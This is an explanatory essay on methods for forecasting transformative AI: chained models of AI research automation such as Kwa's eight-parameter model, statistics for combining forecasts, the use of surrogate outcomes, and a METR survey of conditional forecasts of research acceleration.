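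Even in this short chain, the growth of algorithmic efficiency is poorly measured. The implied rate is about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Whitfill and colleagues calculate it by dividing the growth of time horizon by *ε* and subtracting the growth of compute, so a small error in *ε* causes a large error in the result.

### Kwa's eight parameters

Thomas Kwa wanted a version of the AI Futures Model that people could understand and that didn't depend on time horizon. The result, which he built and wrote up for METR in about 15 hours, has eight parameters and two equations:

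d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1−*β*)

*f* = *σ*(*v* × (ln(*C* × *S*) − ln *E*₀)).

*S* is again software efficiency, *C* is compute, and *L* is the number of human researchers. *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, *E*₀ is the effective compute at which that share reaches half, and *σ* is the S-curve used for benchmarks. In this model, AI does its tasks so quickly that they never hold up the work, so researchers concentrate on the rest and their labour becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive.

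Kwa set the model's parameters by educated guesswork. In the model, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, and AI could then do 25% to 50% of the tasks. Raising that share from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer as the simulations. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% of tasks takes about two million times as much effective compute. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), so this would take 5.7 years, until the second half of 2031. Kwa's median is slightly later, 2032, presumably because chips and staff grow more slowly after 2029 and ideas get harder to find.

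AI's own contribution to research output is small compared with that of compute growth. Raising *f* from 37.5% to 99% makes human labour 62 times as productive, but with *α* at about 0.21, the middle of the range, research output rises only 2.4-fold, whereas four years of compute growth raise it 14-fold. This is why changing labour's share of research barely changes the date in Kwa's model.

The ranges also rule out an explosion on a fixed supply of chips and researchers. Once *f* is close to 1, research output grows in proportion to *S*^(*αv*), so growth can keep speeding up only if *αv* is greater than *β*. Kwa's highest value for *αv* is 0.23, and the lowest for *β* is 0.3. Kwa deliberately chose conservative assumptions, leaving out research taste and never letting AI do 100% of the tasks. The model still gives 2032, which is some evidence that a forecast in the early 2030s doesn't depend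 on the most dramatic parts of the AI Futures Model. This evidence isn't independent, because Kwa took much of the structure and some of the inputs from that model.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also assumes that AI never automates all of research, but gets an explosion in 49% of simulations. In the model, AI learns to do more kinds of research task and gets more done per chip on the tasks it can already do. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people limit the speed of research, and if it only learns new tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work.

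Tadepalli expresses each kind of improvement as a return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. The estimate for new tasks is 3.45, well above 1, but the estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The model doesn't account for a shortage of chips for experiments.

### How many links?

An extrapolated trend line doesn't respond to changes in the causes behind it. If chip production slows in 2028, or AI starts to do most research, the line for time horizon continues as before. A chain that links time horizon to these causes can bend at the right moment, provided the link is roughly correct. This is the best reason to add links, and both a slowdown and a speedup seem likely within a few years.

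Adding only some of the relevant links can make a forecast worse, though. Davidson's estimate rose from 8 years to 12 with a better account of human investment, then fell to 5 with AI's contribution included. Stopping after the first improvement would have left the estimate further from the final figure than the crude version was. Whitfill and colleagues include the slowdown in compute but not AI's contribution, so their dates are likely to be too late if that contribution is large.

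Links also help forecasters find out why they disagree, which a single predicted date would hide. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still expect human-level AI at very different times, because they disagree about what the scores mean for real work. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. A chain can also show what is most worth measuring. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

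Critics of the *AI 2027* model argued that its builders could draw a plausible trend towards almost any date, because they chose the shape of the curve and set several of its parameters by hand. The critics objected especially to the steepening curve for time horizon, which reaches infinity at a fixed date regardless of the data, and said the builders had not made it prominent enough. The builders accepted that criticism and conceded that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical path. One critic saw more value in METR's plain trend, despite its faults, because METR had measured it independently of anyone's intuitions about AI.

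Kwa also says that complex models are more sensitive to their assumptions and more prone to overfitting, which means matching accidents in past data. But most of the 33 parameters have no data to fit. For example, no record exists of how a company performs with unlimited coders, so nothing corrects a bad guess until the forecast itself fails. Shorter models partly share this problem. Kwa would like to backtest the eight-parameter version but thinks it probably isn't feasible, because AI did so little research before 2025.

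Using the same model hasn't brought the AI Futures Project's own forecasters closer together either. A reader of the mid-2026 update pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for AI as good as top experts were no closer than before, even though they also see the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The remaining gap suggests that the parameters people choose by judgement still determine much of the answer.

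Forecasts with fewer links still depend on judgement. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ points out that the essay series *Situational Awareness* extended the trend in effective compute five years ahead to the arrival of automated AI research, but that the level of compute needed was a subjective guess. When a forecast has only one link, all of its uncertainty is in that one estimate.

Whether to split an estimate up depends on how well the forecaster knows its parts. Suppose a direct guess at a threshold has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Three independent links with standard deviations of one order each would reduce that slightly, to √3, or about 1.7 orders. If each link's standard deviation is 1.2 orders, the total is about 2.1, which is worse than the direct guess. If all three links depend on the same guess about how useful AI is, their errors add directly, giving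 3 orders in the first case and 3.6 in the second.

By this standard, a forecast of when the automated coder will arrive should include the growth of compute, which companies plan years ahead, and AI's effect on research, which is uncertain but already too large to ignore. It gains little from including research taste, which hardly affects the result before coding is automated. A forecast of what happens afterwards must include taste, even though it is hard to measure. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats that later period separately, starting once AI has automated AI research, so errors about when that happens don't affect its estimate of how fast progress goes from there. It holds compute for experiments fixed and uses three main parameters.

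## Combining forecasts made from different variables

A forecaster can predict one date from training compute and another from research acceleration, then average the two instead of chaining the variables together. In 1969, the economists Bates and Granger worked out how much weight each of two forecasts should get. Their example, which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces, combined forecasts of airline passenger miles flown in 1953.

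### The optimal weights

Suppose neither forecast tends to be too early or too late. Let their errors have standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ and correlation *ρ*. If the first forecast gets weight *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is

*w*²*σ*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρσ*₁*σ*₂.

This is smallest when

*w* = (*σ*₂² − *ρσ*₁*σ*₂) / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂).

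In an invented example, a compute-based forecast puts transformative AI in 2033, with a standard deviation of 5 years, and a research-based forecast puts it in 2028, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. If the errors are independent, the compute forecast gets a weight of 6.25 ÷ 31.25, or 20%, and the combined date is 0.2 × 2033 + 0.8 × 2028 = 2029. The table shows what happens if the errors are correlated.

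| Correlation | Weight on compute forecast | Combined date | Standard deviation, optimal weights | Standard deviation, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2029.0 | 2.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 0.3 | 11% | 2028.5 | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2028.0 | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.7 | −18% | 2027.1 | 2.4 years | 3.5 years |

To see why the weight falls to zero, suppose the correlation comes from a single cause, such as an unexpected chip shortage, that shifts the true date by the same amount relative to both forecasts. A shared error with a standard deviation of 1.9 years produces a correlation of 0.3. At a correlation of 0.5, the shared error has a standard deviation of 2.5 years and accounts for all of the research forecast's error. The compute forecast then contains the same error plus some of its own, so it adds no information.

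When the correlation is above 0.5, the optimal weight on the compute forecast is negative. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) shows that this happens whenever the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. The shared cause must then affect the compute forecast more strongly than the research forecast. If the compute forecast is the later of the two, this suggests that both are too late, and the best estimate is earlier than either. Few forecasters know the correlation well enough to act on this. Ignoring the compute forecast loses little accuracy, since at a correlation of 0.7 it raises the standard deviation only from 2.4 years to 2.5.

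In this example, combining the forecasts lowers the standard deviation by only about three months compared with the research forecast alone, even if their errors are independent. But it moves the date by a year, so the weights still matter.

The standard deviation from the formula also doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasts are. With independent errors, a gap of five years is unremarkable, because the difference between the forecasts has a standard deviation of 5.6 years. If the compute forecast were 2060, the formula would give 2034, with the same standard deviation of 2.2 years. But a gap of 32 years would be almost six standard deviations, which suggests that at least one forecast is much worse than its author thinks. It would be better to find out which one than to average them.

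Both forecasts must also be central estimates of the same event. Before averaging a date for automated AI research with a date for transformative AI, a forecaster has to add the expected time between the two to the first date. If Karnofsky is right that the biological anchors give a soft upper limit, averaging that limit with a central estimate would give a date that is too late.

### Why the errors are probably shared

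Forecasting methods that look different can still make similar errors. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, the time-based and production-based forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, even though the production-based forecasts used actual later production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

One reason is that cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. For most of the technologies it grew at a fairly steady rate, so it added little information beyond the date. If it grows at a constant rate, the two methods give identical forecasts. Both methods also start from the latest known cost, and neither can predict later shocks to it.

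Compute-based and research-based AI forecasts may have a similar problem, because a slowdown in compute would hold back research as well as training. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, it also slows growth in time horizon. A war over Taiwan or a strict international agreement could therefore delay both forecast dates.

Such a slowdown would probably delay the later date more. If everything after the start of 2027 took 50% longer, an event expected at the start of 2028 would arrive six months late, and one expected at the start of 2033 would arrive three years late. The correlation in the example could therefore exceed 0.5.

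Forecasters also copy assumptions from each other. A mistake in the biological anchors, for example, would also affect Davidson's takeoff model and GATE. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat this as stronger evidence because they consider the methods independent. The methods are probably less independent than that, because the people behind them have seen the same AI models and often read the same forecasts. If three equally accurate methods have errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging them is only as good as averaging 1.5 independent methods. Adding more methods with the same correlation could never make the average as good as that of two independent methods.

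The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also provides evidence on shared errors. In its survey from late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment, the set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five. But the institute had earlier found that both experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

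Forecasters don't always err in the same direction. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The median was 20 points too low on a fifth, the cybersecurity test Cybench. Many respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores. Averaging in forecasts from more people who reasoned this way would not have removed the error.

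### When equal weights do better

A plain average of forecasts is often more accurate than one with weights calculated from past errors. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data in the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods. A median of four simple models came sixth overall for point forecasts.

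Claeskens and colleagues explain this by treating the estimated weight as a source of error. If it is right on average and independent of the forecasts, it adds

variance of the weight × variance of the difference between the forecasts

to the combined error. Equal weights add (*w* − ½)² times the same variance of the difference, where *w* is the true optimal weight. Equal weights therefore win if the standard deviation of the estimated weight is larger than the distance between the optimal weight and one half.

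In the invented example with independent errors, the optimal weight is 30 percentage points from one half. A handful of past forecasts from each method would be enough to estimate the weight with a smaller error than that. But if the standard deviations were 3 and 2.5 years, the optimal weight on compute would be 41%, only 9 points from one half. By a rough calculation, a forecaster would then need about thirty past pairs of forecasts before estimated weights did as well as equal ones.

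Structural change makes the problem worse, because weights estimated before the change may not suit the period after it. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites this as a second reason why simple averages do well. A third reason is that the forecasts are often all weak, so the optimal weights are nearly equal.

Forecasters of transformative AI have no past pairs of forecasts and outcomes to learn from. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, and transformative AI will arrive at most once. Forecasters therefore have to choose any weights by judging how large the errors are likely to be and how strongly they are correlated.

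Equal weights still aren't the right default, though they make sense when a forecaster has no good reason to think one method is much more accurate than the other. In the example, equal weights give a forecast of 2030.5 with a standard deviation of 2.8 years, which is worse than the research forecast alone. If the errors are independent, a plain average beats the better forecast only when the worse forecast's standard deviation is less than 1.7 times the better one's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 1.3 times.

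It is easy to be too confident in the forecast with the shorter record. Having to estimate the noise from only five yearly changes doubles the expected squared error. If the 2.5-year standard deviation in the example left this out, correcting it would raise the compute forecast's weight from 20% to 33% and move the date to 2029.7. If the original standard deviations are kept but the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the date is 2028. So reasonable disagreements about the weights move this date by less than two years, less than the standard deviation of either forecast.

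### When a nearer variable can stand in for the outcome

Weighting the research forecast at 80% or more assumes that research acceleration is a good guide to transformative AI. Doctors and economists make a similar assumption when they use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for an outcome that takes years to observe. For example, doctors may use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

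A plausible surrogate can be badly misleading. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes two examples. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths from them. A drug for severe sepsis helped more patients recover from shock within 72 hours but raised the death rate.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined when a surrogate is valid. *Informed decision‐making* explains that the surrogate must predict the outcome and capture all of the treatment's effect on it. Once doctors know a patient's value on the surrogate, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome. The heartbeat measurements failed this condition because the heart drugs harmed patients in ways the measurements did not show.

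Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, extend the idea to several surrogates. Using older data that include both the surrogates and the long-term outcome, they fit a model that predicts the outcome from the surrogates. They then apply that model to a new experiment that measured only the surrogates. In the simplest case, they multiply the treatment's effect on each surrogate by a coefficient from the older data and add up the results. A chained AI forecast converts one variable into the next in much the same way, but the coefficient is often a guess.

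The method worked well in a test on a Californian job-training programme. Athey and colleagues hid the long-term results for one of four locations and estimated them using data from the other three. Six quarters of employment data were enough to closely estimate the programme's nine-year effect, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's.

The method depends on three conditions, which AI variables meet poorly. In the table, "treatment" means anything that might bring transformative AI closer, such as a new training method or a larger supply of chips.

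| Condition | What it requires | The problem with AI variables |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Nothing unmeasured affects both who gets the treatment and how they do, as in a randomised trial | Companies add chips, staff and AI tools at the same time |
| Surrogacy | The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome | Reinforcement learning greatly improved OpenAI's models while pretraining loss hardly changed |
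| Comparability | The surrogate predicts the outcome equally well in the old and new data, and the old data cover the values found in the new | Nobody has data on transformative AI, and thresholds usually lie beyond any value yet observed |

The first failure matters least to a forecaster who only wants a date. They don't need to know whether AI or hiring caused Anthropic's acceleration, as long as the same mixture of causes continues. If the mixture changes, surrogacy becomes important. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses ad clicks to predict sales. The prediction may work for informative ads but fail for clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Similarly, training on tasks that a computer can check may lengthen a model's time horizon without improving its research judgement as much.

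Research acceleration probably comes closest to satisfying surrogacy, because a company that speeds up its research gets better models sooner, whether the speedup comes from better algorithms, more chips or automated coding. Some causes can still change the economic effects without changing the pace of research. For example, a government could delay those effects by letting companies continue their research but forbidding them to sell the results.

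Research acceleration meets the comparability condition no better than the other variables do, because no one has yet observed an economy in which AI does all the research. Athey and colleagues also prove that their three conditions have no testable implications without data on treatment, surrogates and outcome together. A forecaster therefore can't use today's AI data alone to check whether the final link is valid.

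Companies can often check such forecasts by waiting. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used early data to predict customers' revenue over 18 months, then compared the predictions with the actual results. After the first month, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from the real ones. But choosing which customers to target by maximising their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach. The early data were useful only after the researchers had learned how to predict long-term revenue from them.

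AI forecasters could do the same for outcomes short of transformative AI. METR's review of code that passed SWE-bench already compares a surrogate, the test score, with a more important outcome, whether maintainers would accept the code. Athey and colleagues propose a library of such comparisons, so that researchers can see which surrogates have worked before. They also recommend using several surrogates together. For example, the time people spend on a website helps to show which clicks reflected no real interest. For software, a forecaster could combine the amount of code written with the number of releases and how many people use them. This would improve the links in the chain up to useful software, but the last link would still depend on judgement.

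### Asking forecasters for the missing link

Forecasters can estimate a link without data by asking people what they would expect if the earlier variable reached a certain value. METR (2025) tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight experts, all with some experience forecasting AI trends.

The survey's main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. Participants gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it grew tenfold a year over those six years, tripling the pace would mean growing a thousandfold a year. Participants also estimated how the probability would change if AI reached certain levels of ability.

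The unconditional median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18% on the condition that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The condition that AI scored above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, made little difference because many participants already expected this by 2027. One participant also expected some training to the test, which would mean the score no longer indicated real research ability.

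When forecasters assume that AI succeeds on month-long projects, the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts of acceleration shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that such success would settle most of the disagreement, but nearly all of the movement is among superforecasters. The experts' median hardly changes. They may have thought success on these projects had little bearing on acceleration, or they may have already been so sure AI would succeed that assuming it did barely changed their forecasts, in which case the link could still be strong.

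Asking for the probability of the condition would help to tell them apart. If a single forecaster gave the superforecasters' two medians, 18% if AI passed the test and 8% overall, that person's probability of AI passing could be at most 8 ÷ 18, or 44%. The experts' medians set no useful limit. This calculation is only a guide, because a group's medians need not be consistent with each other, as one person's probabilities should be.

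Respondents disagreed more about the effect of a different condition, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The experts in the survey thought this would make a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The survey then covered the next link, from acceleration to extreme events in society, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each of the four events, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their probabilities by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained. A fivefold increase from 0.4%, for example, gives only 2%.

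Part of the gap may come from how participants understood the question. In their written explanations, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while superforecasters were split. So some participants were estimating the effects of faster progress, and others the effects of AI able to do most human work. Superforecasters also doubted that such AI would cause the events, because of technical and physical limits and because people would intervene.

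Participants could also interpret METR's definition of effective compute differently. It counted two models made with different algorithms as equally capable if an imaginary panel of experts would judge them to have the same economic value, so participants had to guess how the panel would judge models that did not exist. METR's summary also describes the acceleration as fitting the past three years of progress, up to GPT-5, into every year, whereas the formal question uses 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. Someone who thought progress had sped up since 2024 would consider the summary's version harder to achieve.

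Even a well-understood conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of one variable on another. If AI can do month-long research projects by 2027, chip supplies have probably remained adequate, and a participant may raise the probability of acceleration because of those supplies. A forecaster who uses the answer in a chained model that already includes chip supplies would count their effect twice.

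METR calls the results suggestive and warns some of the medians are fragile, because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. A larger survey could replace the imaginary panel with a published measure, such as points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and ask separately what participants would expect if AI failed each test. It could also ask whether they think a threefold acceleration means AI can do most human work, and compare the answers of those who agree on that.
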